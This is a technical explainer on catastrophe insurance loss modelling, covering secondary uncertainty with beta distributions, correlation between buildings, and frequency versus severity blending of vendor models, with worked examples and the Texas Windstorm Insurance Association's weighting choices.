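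Let m be the mean divided by the exposure, and s the standard deviation divided by the exposure. Then

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

α = m × k

β = (1 − m) × k.

A larger standard deviation gives a smaller k and a wider distribution. The standard deviation of a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean m cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), and it reaches that limit only if every loss is either zero or total. Varghese and Rau-Chaplin therefore cap the standard deviation just below this limit.

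The limit is easy to exceed by accident. One example event in Homer and Li has a mean of 300, a standard deviation of 1,200 and an exposure of 5,000, but the largest standard deviation possible with that mean and exposure is 1,187. The paper's simulation still produces a plausible-looking loss for this event because it uses the standard deviation divided by the mean, where the paper's formula has the mean divided by the standard deviation. Another event has a mean of 200 and a stated standard deviation of 700, but the printed parameters give a standard deviation of only 57. The paper's formula is correct, but readers should not copy the example's parameters.

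### One event worked by hand

Suppose an event has an annual rate of 1%, an exposure of $400 million, a mean loss of $100 million and a standard deviation of $77.5 million. Then m is 0.25 and s² is 0.0375, so k = 0.1875/0.0375 − 1 = 4. This gives α = 1 and β = 3. For a Beta(1,3) distribution, the chance that the loss exceeds x million dollars is (1 − x/400)³.

To get a loss curve from a whole table of such events, the modeller multiplies each event's rate by the chance that its loss exceeds x, then adds up the results:

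rate of losses above x = sum over events of (event's rate × chance that its loss exceeds x).

Stephenson and colleagues give this formula for the expected number of losses above a threshold. The OEP is then 1 − exp(−rate), as before. If each event has a fixed loss, its chance of exceeding the threshold is either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The rates for the single event here are as follows.

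| Loss threshold | Annual rate above it, loss fixed at $100m | Annual rate above it, with secondary uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | 1% | 0.67% |
| $100m | 0 | 0.42% |
| $200m | 0 | 0.125% |
| $300m | 0 | 0.016% |

A loss above $200 million was impossible when the event's loss was fixed, but now has a return period of about 800 years. The average annual loss is $1 million in both cases, because the beta distribution still has a mean of $100 million. Secondary uncertainty also lowers part of the curve. The rate of losses above $50 million falls by a third, because the event can now cause a loss below $50 million.

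The change matters most to reinsurers, who often cover only a slice, or layer, of the loss. For example, a layer of $200 million above $200 million covers the part of any loss between $200 million and $400 million. If the event always costs $100 million, the reinsurer never pays for it. With secondary uncertainty, the loss reaches the layer 12.5% of the time, and the reinsurer then pays $50 million on average. The expected payment is therefore $6.25 million per event, or $62,500 a year.

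Secondary uncertainty has the opposite effect on a lower layer, reducing its average payout. If the loss were fixed at $100 million, a layer of $50 million above $50 million would pay its full $50 million each time. With secondary uncertainty it pays about $27 million on average, because many possible losses are too small to fill it. A reinsurer that ignored the spread would charge too much for the lower layer and nothing for the higher one.

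Secondary uncertainty can greatly increase a high layer's expected loss even when some events' mean losses already reach the layer. Aggregate's *Catastrophe Modeling* gives an example with three equally likely events, whose mean losses are 100, 200 and 1,100, and an average of 1.6 events a year. For a layer of 1,000 above 1,000, secondary uncertainty raises the expected annual loss from 53 to 154, while the expected annual loss before reinsurance stays at 747. Nearly all of the increase comes from the largest event. Its mean is only 100 above the bottom of the layer, so a smaller loss can reduce the layer's loss by at most 100, while a larger one can increase it by up to 900.

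Deductibles have the same effect on a single building. In an example from Wong and colleagues, the average expected damage is 7% of the building's value and the owner pays the first 10%. A model that used only the average would assign the whole loss to the owner. With the full distribution of possible damage, the owner's expected loss is 5.2% of the building's value and the insurer's is 1.8%.

The spread also affects how far the curve extends. In a year loss table with 10,000 simulated years, the 10,000-year loss is the largest in the table. An RMS curve built from event distributions can give figures for return periods of more than a million years, according to the Lloyd's Market Association, which advises putting very little confidence in them.

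### Adding up many buildings

The spread of an event's total loss depends heavily on how correlated damage is between buildings. Fathom explains this with two flooded buildings. The first is under one foot of water. The model draws a random number, 0.7, and so uses the 70th percentile of damage for that depth, say 40%. The second is under three feet. If damage is fully correlated, the model uses 0.7 again and might get 60%. If damage is independent, it draws a new number, and the second building may have little damage.

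Dong and Wong, in *Portfolio Theory for Earthquake Insurance Risk Assessment*, apply a reinsurance programme to the 100-building portfolio from the earlier earthquake example, which has an expected loss of $1 million. If the buildings' losses are independent, the reinsurers' expected share is $200,000, the same as with no uncertainty. If the losses are fully correlated, their share rises to $313,605. The policyholder's share falls from $500,000 to $255,909, because more of the expected loss comes from outcomes far above the deductible.

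Dong and Wong considered a full simulation of every building viable only in theory at the time, so they proposed a short cut. They calculate the standard deviation of the total as

f × (sum of the standard deviations) + (1 − f) × √(sum of the squared standard deviations).

The weight f is 1 if losses are fully correlated and 0 if they are independent. In a formula fitted to simulations, f starts at about 0.41 and falls as the portfolio becomes more diversified. Geographic spread has the largest effect.

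The RMS table splits the standard deviation into a correlated part and an independent part. When an insurer combines portfolios, it adds the correlated parts. It squares the independent parts, adds the squares and takes the square root. In Homer and Li's example, an event has an independent part of 400 and a correlated part of 300 for personal policies, and 300 and 200 for commercial ones. The combined independent part is √(400² + 300²) = 500, and the combined correlated part is 300 + 200 = 500. The total standard deviation is the sum of the two, 1,000, compared with 1,200 without diversification.

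As with the earlier flood contracts, only the independent part of the uncertainty averages out as a portfolio grows. Suppose each building has a mean loss of 10, an independent standard deviation of 10 and a correlated standard deviation of 2.

| Number of buildings | Mean loss | Independent part | Correlated part | Total as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 120% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 30% |
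| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21% |

However many buildings the insurer adds, the total will not fall below 20% of the mean.

Homer and Li point out that adding the two parts is an approximation. If the parts came from unrelated errors, the standard deviation for 100 buildings would be √(100² + 200²), or 224, instead of 300, so the simple sum is the more cautious choice.

A reinsurer also has to link the losses of different insurers hit by the same storm. Varghese and Rau-Chaplin describe a method that draws heavily on industry practice:

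1. Each time an event occurs in the simulation, draw one random number that all the reinsurance programmes share, and a separate one for each programme.
2. Convert these numbers to values from a normal distribution. For each programme, multiply the shared value by the correlated standard deviation and the separate value by the independent one, then add the results.
3. Rescale the sum, convert it back to a percentile, and read the loss at that percentile from the beta distribution.

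If the two standard deviations are equal for two programmes, the normal values behind their losses have a correlation of 0.5, so a storm that is unexpectedly costly for one insurer will tend to be costly for the other too.

### Sampling instead of fitting a beta

A single beta distribution for an event's total loss does not describe how the damage is spread across individual houses, which matters because deductibles often apply to each house. Suppose an event causes average damage of 10% across a village of identical houses, and each policy has a deductible of 10% of the house's value. If every house suffers exactly 10% damage, the insurer pays nothing. If one house in ten is destroyed and the rest are untouched, the insurer pays 9% of the village's total value.

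Newer models handle this by using damage distributions for each building. They also allow for buildings with no damage, whereas an ordinary beta distribution gives zero probability to a loss of exactly zero. Verisk's *Next Generation Financial Modeling for Residential and Small Business Lines* describes distributions with a spike at no damage, another at total damage, and a four-parameter curve in between. Verisk chose this form after analysing insurance claims.

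Verisk also uses claims to estimate correlation. To add a building's loss to the loss of its contents, the model takes a weighted average of two distributions of the sum, one that assumes the losses are independent and one that assumes they are as closely linked as possible. In Verisk's hurricane example, a 60% weight on the closely linked case matched the claims almost exactly. *Direct and Hierarchical Models for Aggregating Spatially Dependent Catastrophe Risks* (Wójcik, Liu and Guin, 2019) provides fast algorithms for the harder problem of adding losses across many locations.

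Moody's offers both an older framework that calculates losses analytically and high-definition (HD) models that simulate them. According to Moody's *HD Models*, the simulations sample damage from each event separately for each location and type of cover, then apply the policy terms to the sampled losses. Current HD models include those for European windstorm, Japanese earthquake and US inland flood.

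Oasis LMF's software divides hazard intensity and damage into bins. For each level of damage, it multiplies the probability of each intensity by the probability of that damage at that intensity, then adds up the results. It samples from the resulting distribution. Because the method assumes no particular shape, the distribution can have two peaks, as it might if a roof either holds or comes off.

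Sampling damage adds to the simulation error in the curve. Moody's (2024) lets users choose how many simulated periods to run and how many damage samples to take for each, and advises looking for the point where further samples no longer change the results much.

### What a curve "with secondary uncertainty" leaves out

Users can often switch secondary uncertainty on or off when they produce a curve. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar give sample wording that defines a company's 100-year loss with "no demand surge or secondary uncertainty". (Demand surge is the rise in repair costs after a disaster.) Even with secondary uncertainty switched on, the curve mostly doesn't allow for the model being wrong.

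For example, suppose experts disagree about the worked event's annual rate, and think 0.2% and 1.8% equally likely. The average is still 1%, so the curve still gives a rate of 0.125% for losses above $200 million. But the true rate of such losses would be either 0.025% or 0.225%, depending on which experts are right, and the beta distribution does not reflect this disagreement.

An error in the damage estimate can matter as much. If the event's true mean loss is $133 million and its losses follow a Beta(1,2) distribution, the rate of losses above $200 million doubles to 0.25%, and the average annual loss rises by a third. Secondary uncertainty spreads losses around the model's mean, so it can't correct a mean that is too low.

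A band around the curve can be misread in the same way. In *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes*, Latchman gives an example from AIR in which the 250-year loss is $10 million, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $7 million and $19 million. Latchman explains that this band comes from differences in how similar buildings respond to the same event, though it could be mistaken for the model's margin of error.

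Latchman also notes that such bands narrow, relative to the loss, as the number of locations increases. The method Latchman describes combines the buildings' distributions by multiplying their probabilities, which treats damage at different buildings as independent for a given event. A large national portfolio could therefore have a very narrow band. Yet Guy Carpenter (2011) reported a two-standard-error interval of 50% to 230% of the modelled PML for such a portfolio, similar to the national band given earlier.

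Wong and colleagues found that uncertainty about event rates alone could put the 95th percentile of an exceedance probability at 1.15 to 1.75 times the best estimate. The ratio was higher for larger losses and more concentrated portfolios.

The choice of model adds more uncertainty. For Florida's hurricane commission, Charles Watson and Mark Johnson combined nine published wind models, four treatments of surface friction, nine damage functions and three ways of generating events to make 972 hurricane models. Guin reports that the gap between the highest and lowest losses was extremely wide in most Florida counties, but argues that the range may overstate the uncertainty because some of the models perform poorly against historical losses. That is a good reason to discard those models, but secondary uncertainty within one vendor's model is still no substitute for comparing the credible models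 that remain.

### How much of the spread is ignorance?

Guin classes both primary and secondary uncertainty as partly random and partly due to lack of knowledge. For secondary uncertainty, the split between independent and correlated errors is a useful first guide to which part is random and which is due to lack of knowledge, because errors shared by many buildings are more likely to come from something the modeller doesn't know.

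One such error, which better data could reduce, is in the average damage for a type of building. Dong and Wong put its typical size at 38.7% for a portfolio of one building type, falling to 17.3% if the portfolio is spread evenly over five types whose errors are independent.

The match isn't exact, though. Not knowing a building's address is ignorance, but if the insurer misplaces thousands of buildings in unrelated directions, the errors largely cancel out.

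Varghese and Rau-Chaplin's method draws a new shared random number every time an event occurs, even where the correlated part represents ignorance. But if the vulnerability curve for wooden houses is too low, it is too low in every storm. Separate draws don't affect the chance that a single storm exceeds a given loss, provided the spread reflects the modeller's real doubt, but they understate the spread of the year's total. Suppose three storms strike in a year, each with a mean loss of 100 and a correlated standard deviation of 40. With a new draw for each storm, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √3 × 40, or about 69. If the same error applies to all three, it is 3 × 40, or 120.

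Independent loss draws can also make storm clustering fade from the count of very large losses. Stephenson and colleagues show that secondary uncertainty has this effect when a modeller adds clustering separately to each row of the event table. A row may produce several storms in one year, but each storm has only a small, independent chance of causing an extreme loss, so extreme losses rarely occur together.

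A simulation that draws a new error for each event also doesn't update its cost estimates after an event. If a storm costs more than expected at every wooden house in its path, the insurer should raise its estimate for the next storm, just as it should after a flood at the building with the uncertain rate.

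## Averaging probabilities or averaging losses

An insurer that runs two catastrophe models on the same properties gets two loss curves, which differ even when both include secondary uncertainty. The insurer usually needs a single curve to buy reinsurance or report to a rating agency. Many insurers average the two, which the industry calls blending. They can average the losses at each probability or the probabilities at each loss, and the two methods give different results.

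Frequency blending averages the models' probabilities at each loss amount, while severity blending averages their losses at each probability. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) gives a small example of each. If the 100-year loss is 200 in model A and 300 in model B, an equally weighted severity blend gives 250. If the chance of losing more than 200 is 1% in A and 2% in B, an equally weighted frequency blend gives 1.5%.

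Each model has a weight w, usually the insurer's degree of belief in it, and the weights add up to 1. Write EP₁(x) for the first model's chance of a loss above x, and loss₁(p) for its loss at exceedance probability p. Then

frequency blend: EP(x) = w₁ × EP₁(x) + w₂ × EP₂(x) + …

severity blend: loss(p) = w₁ × loss₁(p) + w₂ × loss₂(p) + …

Forecasting researchers call frequency blending the linear opinion pool and severity blending quantile averaging. A quantile is the value at a given probability, such as the 100-year loss. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the two methods vertical and horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each averages the curves on a graph with probability on the vertical axis.

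### Two models, worked through

Suppose model A's curve is 0.1·exp(−x/100) and model B's is 0.1·exp(−x/200), where x is the year's total loss in millions of dollars. Both models give a 10% chance of some loss each year, but when a loss occurs it is twice as large on average under B.

Model A's loss at probability p is 100·ln(0.1/p), and model B's is 200·ln(0.1/p). The equally weighted severity blend averages these losses to give x = 150·ln(0.1/p), which is the curve p = 0.1·exp(−x/150).

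The equal frequency blend is 0.05·exp(−x/100) + 0.05·exp(−x/200). To find the loss x at probability p, we set the blend equal to p and substitute u = exp(−x/200), which gives u² + u = 20p. For the 100-year loss, p = 0.01, so u = 0.1708 and x = −200·ln(0.1708) ≈ 353.

| | Model A | Model B | Severity blend | Frequency blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year loss | 69 | 139 | 104 | 96 |
| 100-year loss | 230 | 461 | 345 | 353 |
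| 1,000-year loss | 461 | 921 | 691 | 786 |
| Average annual loss | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Both methods give the same AAL, which is the area under the curve. Frequency blending averages the heights of the two models' curves and severity blending averages their widths, so both produce the average of the two areas. Because their areas are equal, neither blended curve can lie above the other everywhere. Here they cross at a loss of 289, which has a return period of about 69 years.

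Two points on the severity blend show why the curves cross. Its 20-year loss is 104. The chance of exceeding that amount is 3.5% in model A and 5.9% in model B. The average is 4.7%, which is below 5%, so the frequency blend is lower there. The severity blend's 1,000-year loss is 691, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.01% in A and 0.32% in B. The average is 0.16%, well above 0.1%, so the frequency blend is higher. Here A's probability can't be more than 0.1 percentage points below the severity blend's, because it can't go below zero, but B's can be several times higher.

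Far out in the tail, A contributes almost nothing to the frequency blend, so the blend's probability is about half of B's. The frequency blend's 1,000-year loss is therefore close to B's 500-year loss of 782. The severity blend's loss is 25% below B's at every return period.

For rare losses, frequency blending can be less cautious than severity blending. In *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, Dietz and Niehörster (2020) blended 15 equally weighted curves for hurricane damage to about five million Florida homes. The frequency blend gave lower losses than the severity blend, which they attribute to the slopes of the more pessimistic curves. One of the 15 models was an outlier on the high side. With a weight of one fifteenth, that model could lift the blended probability to 0.5% by itself only if its own probability were 7.5%. A severity blend includes one fifteenth of that model's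 very large loss at every return period. An outlier with a small weight can therefore raise a severity blend more than a frequency blend at 200 years, and raise the frequency blend more only at much longer return periods.

Dietz and Niehörster say the blends agree exactly in two cases, where the models themselves agree and where their curves have equal slopes across the gap between them. These are the conditions for the blends to coincide along a stretch of curve, but they can still meet at single points, as they do at 289.

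### Where the disagreement between the models goes

In Taylor and Meng's example, two forecasters each give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, one centred on −0.15 and the other on 0.15. Quantile averaging produces a normal distribution centred on zero with the same standard deviation, so the combined forecast is no more uncertain than either original, even though their centres are three standard deviations apart. Averaging the probabilities produces a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.18.

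The law of total variance explains the difference. If L is the loss and M is the model, then

variance of L = average over M of (variance of L given M) + variance over M of (mean of L given M).

The first term is the randomness that the models describe, and the second is their disagreement about the mean. A frequency blend includes both, while the quantile average includes only the first. In Taylor and Meng's example, the first term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the second is 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.0325, or about 0.18².

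A curve of the form 0.1·exp(−x/θ) has a variance of 0.19θ², which is 1,900 for model A and 7,600 for model B, or 4,750 on average. The difference between their AALs of 10 and 20 adds 25, so the frequency blend's variance is 4,775. The severity blend's variance is 4,275, which is 500 lower. Of that 500, 25 comes from the models' different means. The other 475 comes from their different standard deviations, because the severity blend averages the standard deviations while the frequency blend averages the variances.

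Most of the extra uncertainty here is in the tail, since the frequency blend is lower than the severity blend up to 289 and higher beyond. Variance alone doesn't show this. A loss of more than 786 has a return period of about 510 years under Model B and about 26,000 under Model A, so B accounts for 98% of the blended probability. The blended return period of 1,000 years therefore mostly reflects a 50% chance that B is right.

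### Evidence on which average forecasts better

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. The quantile average also performed better on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. One argument for averaging quantiles is that if every forecast is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur about as often as it predicts, averaging the probabilities makes the combined forecast too wide.

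Other data count against quantile averaging. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) used 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions. A statistical test would reject the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them at the 5% level and in 15 at the much stricter 0.1% level. Taylor and Meng also cite mixed results for electricity prices and near-equal accuracy for wave heights.

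These results conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on whether the individual forecasts are too narrow. If they are, averaging their quantiles preserves the overconfidence, while averaging their probabilities offsets some of it. A typical catastrophe model's curve leaves out much of the uncertainty about event rates and vulnerability, so it is more like an overconfident expert's forecast than a calibrated one. This favours frequency blending, but only by analogy, since no one has enough 100-year losses to run the same test on insurers' curves.

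Taylor and Meng propose averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and they choose the angle to fit past outcomes. This works for weekly Covid deaths, one of their test cases. Catastrophe insurers have too few outcomes in the tail to fit even the angle.

In practice, the format of the data can determine which averaging method is used. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* describes software whose default command returns a quantile average if the forecasts are quantiles and a linear pool if they are cumulative probabilities. Similarly, insurers can easily blend severities from a broker's table of losses by return period, but blending frequencies is easier with the simulated years used to build the table.

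### Building one year loss table

Insurers usually do frequency blending by simulation. RMS's *Will it Blend?* calls the result a hybrid year loss table and gives the example of a 70/30 blend of two 10,000-year tables.

1. Run the same exposure data through both models, with the same perils and policy terms.
2. If a model supplies an event loss table, turn it into simulated years. For each year, draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution, pick events in proportion to their rates, and draw a loss for each one.
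3. Draw 7,000 years at random from model A and 3,000 from model B. Keep every year whole, with all its events and losses.
4. Put the 10,000 years in one table and label each with its source.
5. Rank the years by their largest event for the OEP curve and by their total for the AEP curve.

For any loss x, the share of years in the new table with losses above x is about 0.7 times A's share plus 0.3 times B's, which is the frequency blend. Because the years are intact, the insurer can still apply reinsurance terms to each event or look up which storms produced the 100-year loss.

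Discarding years to build a blended table increases simulation error. In a 10,000-year table built equally from the two exponential models, only about 10 years would exceed the 1,000-year loss of 786, nearly all of them from B. The insurer can instead keep all 20,000 years and give each one a probability. In a 70/30 blend, each of A's years would have a probability of 0.7/10,000 and each of B's would have 0.3/10,000.

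An insurer with many portfolios must also apply the same storms to every portfolio in each simulated year. Calder and colleagues first draw a table of years and events without losses, then look up each event's loss for each portfolio in the model that the event came from. Because the portfolios share events, a major hurricane raises losses in the same year for every portfolio in its path.

The CAS seminar slides give an example with 400,000 simulated years, half from each of two models. Losses are in millions.

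| | Model A | Model B | Severity blend | Frequency blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year loss | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 100-year loss | 12.5 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 250-year loss | 24.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 1,000-year loss | 46.5 | 70.3 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
| 10,000-year loss | 93.6 | 253.6 | 173.6 | 191.5 |
| Average annual loss | 0.431 | 0.392 | 0.412 | 0.411 |

In this example, the two blends give almost the same losses at return periods from 50 to 250 years, even though model A's 100-year loss is 61% higher than model B's. The frequency blend is 4% lower than the severity blend at 1,000 years and 10% higher at 10,000 years. The 10,000-year gap is less certain because only about 40 of the 400,000 simulated years exceed the 10,000-year loss, and a rerun could change that count by six or more.

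*Catastrophe Model Blending* (Mao, 2015) shows another way to blend frequencies, by merging the two event loss tables and halving every rate. Each table in the example has seven events. The events with a combined annual rate of 1% are those with losses of at least 4,591 in model A and at least 3,218 in model B. In the merged table, the loss threshold at the same combined rate is 4,400. A severity blend would average the two models' thresholds to get 3,905, although neither model has an event with a loss between 3,504 and 4,200.

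Merging event tables gives almost the same OEP curve as drawing whole years, provided the events are rare. The AEP curve can differ, because a year drawn from the merged table can contain a storm from each model. If the events follow Poisson processes, the variance of the merged table's annual total is exactly the average of the two models' variances, whereas drawing whole years adds a term for their disagreement about the mean. For a three-year contract, the insurer should likewise draw one model for the whole period.

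### The case for each blend

Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for adding up an insurer's total exposure. They treat it as ordinary probability theory:

P(loss above x) = P(loss above x if A is right) × P(A is right) + P(loss above x if B is right) × P(B is right).

An insurer that gives the two exponential models 50% weight each therefore assigns a 0.16% chance to losing more than 691 in a year, so calling 691 its 1,000-year loss would be a mistake. Frequency blending also supplies a set of events, which the insurer needs to calculate reinsurance recoveries and the premiums for reinstating cover after a claim.

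They also argue that frequency blending is consistent with how underwriters already price a contract, which is by averaging the models' expected losses. Severity blending is also consistent with this for the AAL of the whole curve, but the two methods differ for a single layer. For a cover that pays the part of the year's total between 600 and 900, the expected annual payment is 0.02 under model A and 0.77 under model B, for an average of 0.40. The frequency blend also gives 0.40, but the severity blend gives 0.24.

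The argument for severity blending starts from the idea that any single estimate will be wrong. Suppose two equally good models give losses of 100 and 200. Calder and colleagues reason that the true loss has a good chance of lying between them, so an estimate of 150 is unlikely to be badly wrong. If each model is as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors are independent, the true loss lies between them half the time. Shared errors make this less likely.

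Both arguments can be right because they concern different quantities. The severity blend averages the models' 100-year losses, which gives a sensible best guess of the 100-year loss in the correct model. The frequency blend gives the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year, taking into account the insurer's uncertainty about the models. A loss curve is supposed to give the second figure, so frequency blending is the better default for a curve that will be used in further calculations.

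Severity blending is still much simpler. Calder and colleagues call averaging by return period the "common approach", and anyone with two printed curves can do it by hand. RMS adds that averaging curves, whether by probability or by loss, works even for a model with no underlying events, and that the weights can vary along the curve. Underwriters may like being able to vary the weights because they can give their own claims experience more weight at short return periods.

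If the weights change too fast from one return period to the next, the averaged loss can fall as the return period rises. An insurer that relied entirely on B for the 100-year loss and entirely on A for the 250-year loss would get 461 for the first and 322 for the second. RMS also describes an averaged curve as a dead end, because it has no year table behind it and the insurer can't trace a loss back to the events that caused it.

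### Geometric averages

The averages so far have been arithmetic. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* notes that an insurer can also use geometric averages, which for two equally weighted models means multiplying the two values and taking the square root. "A 50/50 blend" can therefore mean at least four different curves, because an insurer can average either probabilities or losses, and can do so arithmetically or geometrically.

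For the two exponential models, a geometric severity blend gives a 1,000-year loss of 651 and an AAL of 14.1. A geometric frequency blend gives 614 and 13.3. Both results are lower than those of either arithmetic blend, and neither preserves the average AAL of 15. If one model assigns zero probability to a loss, the geometric frequency blend does too, whatever probability the other model assigns. An arithmetic frequency blend can still include the largest losses in the more pessimistic model.

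Averaging return periods causes a similar problem. Probabilities of 1% and 2% correspond to return periods of 100 and 50 years. Those periods average 75 years, which corresponds to a probability of 1.33%, whereas averaging the probabilities directly gives 1.5%.

### Crossing a river with three models

Calder and colleagues close with a river-crossing example adapted from one by Lenny Smith, a statistician at the London School of Economics. Their slides show three models of the river separately, then blended by severity and by frequency.

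A simple example shows the danger of averaging severities. A person who is 1.8 metres tall and can't swim has to wade through three stretches of water to reach the other bank. Each of three models predicts a depth of 0.9 metres in two stretches and 3 metres in the third, but they disagree about which stretch is deep. The average predicted depth is 1.6 metres in every stretch, so the severity blend suggests that the person can wade across, even though the person would drown under all three models.

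A frequency blend that keeps each model whole gets this right, because all three of its scenarios include a deep stretch. An insurer's portfolios in different states are a bit like the three stretches of the river. The last slide in the sequence adds unmodelled perils. Any danger in the river that all three models omit will also be missing from a blend of them.

### How blends go wrong in practice

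Calder and colleagues and Mao both warn against varying the weights within an area that a single event can hit, which insurers may want to do because models often differ in quality by region. Suppose that in both models, a storm with a 1% annual chance would cost an insurer $100 million in Florida and another $100 million in Georgia. The insurer gives A a weight of 70% in Florida and 30% in Georgia. At best, it can use the same model for both states in 60% of its simulated years (30% from A and 30% from B). In the other 40%, Florida's losses come from one of A's years and Georgia's from an unrelated year of B's. The chance of losing $200 million falls from the 1% in both models to about 0.6%. The AAL doesn't change, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error.

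Using different models for unrelated perils does not cause this harm. An insurer can simulate hurricane losses with one model and, separately, Japanese earthquake losses with another, then add the losses within each year.

It is harder to use one model for houses and another for offices hit by the same hurricane. The CAS slides suggest matching each event in one model with a similar event in the other, either by landfall location and storm strength or by the rank of its loss within a region. After matching, the correlation between residential losses from model A and commercial losses from model B was 93%, compared with 98% when both came from model B. The rank correlation was 99% either way, but that is weak evidence for the method because matching events by rank would produce a high rank correlation anyway.

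Vendors' event tables also differ in structure. Of the four in the CAS slides, one assigned every event to a particular year and gave all events the same frequency, and the other three did neither. Only one table gave a distribution of losses for each event. An insurer can't simply merge such tables. It can simulate years from each one and combine the years, but only the years from the table with loss distributions will include secondary uncertainty, unless the insurer adds it to the others.

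The models must also cover the same perils. In another CAS example, storm surge adds $4.2 million to a hurricane model's AAL of $22.8 million. If the insurer blended that model equally with one that covered only wind, the result would include just $2.1 million for surge. The wind-only model leaves surge out, so its surge loss of zero shouldn't count as an estimate.

Even a correctly built blend can make loss estimates look more certain than they are. Guy Carpenter shows an uncertainty band around a blended curve that is slightly narrower than the bands around the two original curves, because independent errors partly cancel. Latchman (2014) objects that modellers start with largely the same data, so their models' errors are correlated. Averaging two models with errors of the same size cuts the standard deviation of the error by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 5% if their correlation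 is 0.8. Guy Carpenter accepts that using several models can't make up for the short historical record, which it considers the main source of uncertainty.

Latchman adds that blending discards the information that several views provide, and that blending a good model with a poor one can make the results worse.

### Adjusting one model to resemble another

Many insurers avoid these problems by adjusting one model. Guy Carpenter's Imelda Powers told Evans (2018), in *Typically, re/insurers choose to ‘bend or blend’ their risk modelling needs*, that "bending" a single model was much more common than blending several, partly because it is expensive to license and validate more than one. Green (2026), in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*, describes reinsurers testing their main model against alternatives that have since become easier to deploy.

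Guy Carpenter uses the term "morphing" for adjusting part of model A to resemble model B. Frequencies are easy to adjust this way. If B has a more credible estimate of how often hurricanes strike a region, the insurer scales the rates of A's events there so that they add up to B's total.

The CAS slides give a more careful version for an insurer that prefers model A but doubts its forecast of near-term hurricane activity. A's event rates add up to 1.76 a year in its long-term catalogue and 2.20 in its near-term one, an increase of 25%. If the insurer expects an increase of 13%, it can move each event's rate 52% of the way from its long-term value to its near-term value, since 0.13/0.25 = 0.52. Multiplying every long-term rate by 1.13 would give the same total but would ignore which storms become more common in the near-term catalogue.

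If the two catalogues contain different events, the insurer can draw 48% of its simulated years from the long-term catalogue and 52% from the near-term one. The average stays at 1.99 storms a year, but because this is now a frequency blend, the variance of the annual count rises from 1.99 to 2.04. The extra 0.05 comes from the disagreement between the two catalogues.

Morphing severities is harder because the insurer has to reshape a whole curve. In the storm surge example, surge raises the AAL by 18.5% in model A and by 6% in model B, and the insurer prefers B's figure. It could add 6% to the wind loss of every event, or keep 32.4% of the surge loss that A calculates for each event, which also adds 6% to the AAL. The 1,000-year loss is $494 million with the first method and $475 million with the second. The second is better because it leaves most of the surge in the storms that cause it,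 including the smaller ones. In model A, surge adds 20% to the 10-year loss but only 7% to the 1,000-year loss.

RMS describes a general form of this adjustment, which scales A's event losses to bring A's loss curve closer to B's. The insurer keeps a working year table, and the weights can vary by return period. But suppose Florida storms cause most of A's 250-year loss and Texas storms cause most of B's. Scaling A's losses towards B's total changes the Florida losses and adds nothing for Texas, so the breakdown by state no longer reflects either model.

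### Combining parts of several models

Model fusion builds a new model from the modules of existing ones. For example, an insurer might join one vendor's hurricane tracks and winds to another's vulnerability curves. Dietz and Niehörster distinguish fusion, which combines components to produce one output, from blending, which combines the outputs of complete models.

Guy Carpenter considers fusion close to building one's own model and says that licences usually prevent it. An insurer can approximate it by combining outputs, such as one model's results for houses and another's for offices, but then has to match the events between the models. *The potential for the use of model fusion techniques* (Royse, Hilier and colleagues, 2017) explored "plug and play" catastrophe models as an alternative to the usual black boxes, which give users little control over their contents.

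If A has the better wind module and B has the better vulnerability curves, a blend of the two complete models includes both weaker modules, while a fused model could leave them out. But a vendor may have tuned its modules to work together. If A's winds are too strong, fitting its vulnerability curves to claims will make the curves too low, and the two errors will roughly cancel. Joining A's winds to B's more accurate curves would then overstate the losses. An insurer would need to test the fused model against claims, even if both vendors had already tested theirs.

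## Choosing the weights

An insurer that blends several models has to decide how much weight to give each one. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), the state's insurer of last resort for wind and hail damage on the coast, has used different weights every year since 2021, according to its board papers (TWIA, 2026). Applying each year's weights to the same four loss estimates for 2025 gives funding requirements ranging from $6.2 billion to $7.7 billion.

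### Equal weights and the alternatives

The simplest method gives every model the same weight. Nobody has to rank the vendors or can tilt the weights towards a preferred answer. The result still depends on which models are included. If two of three vendors sell nearly identical models, equal weighting gives what is nearly a single model two-thirds of the total weight.

An insurer can also weight models by how well they have matched past losses, but this needs far more data than most insurers have.

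Weights can also come from expert judgement about the science in each model and how well the model suits the portfolio. TWIA, for example, requires stricter construction and inspection than much of the rest of Texas. Aon, the broker that runs the models for TWIA, warned in a briefing reported by Murphy (2025) in *2026 Funding* that the standard models may not reflect these stricter rules. One reason is that the models group houses into age bands that don't always match the dates when TWIA's rules changed. An insurer could reasonably give more weight to the model whose age bands best match those dates, even without claims data to test it.

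Finally, an insurer can pick the best model for each region and peril, giving it a weight of 100% and the others zero. This works well for perils that strike separately. TWIA could similarly weight the models separately for hurricanes and thunderstorms, but it gives each vendor a single weight for both. Verisk revised its US thunderstorm model in June 2025, while the RMS results that TWIA used have thunderstorm rates from 2013. Someone might trust RMS more on hurricanes and Verisk more on thunderstorms, but couldn't reflect that with a single weight per vendor.

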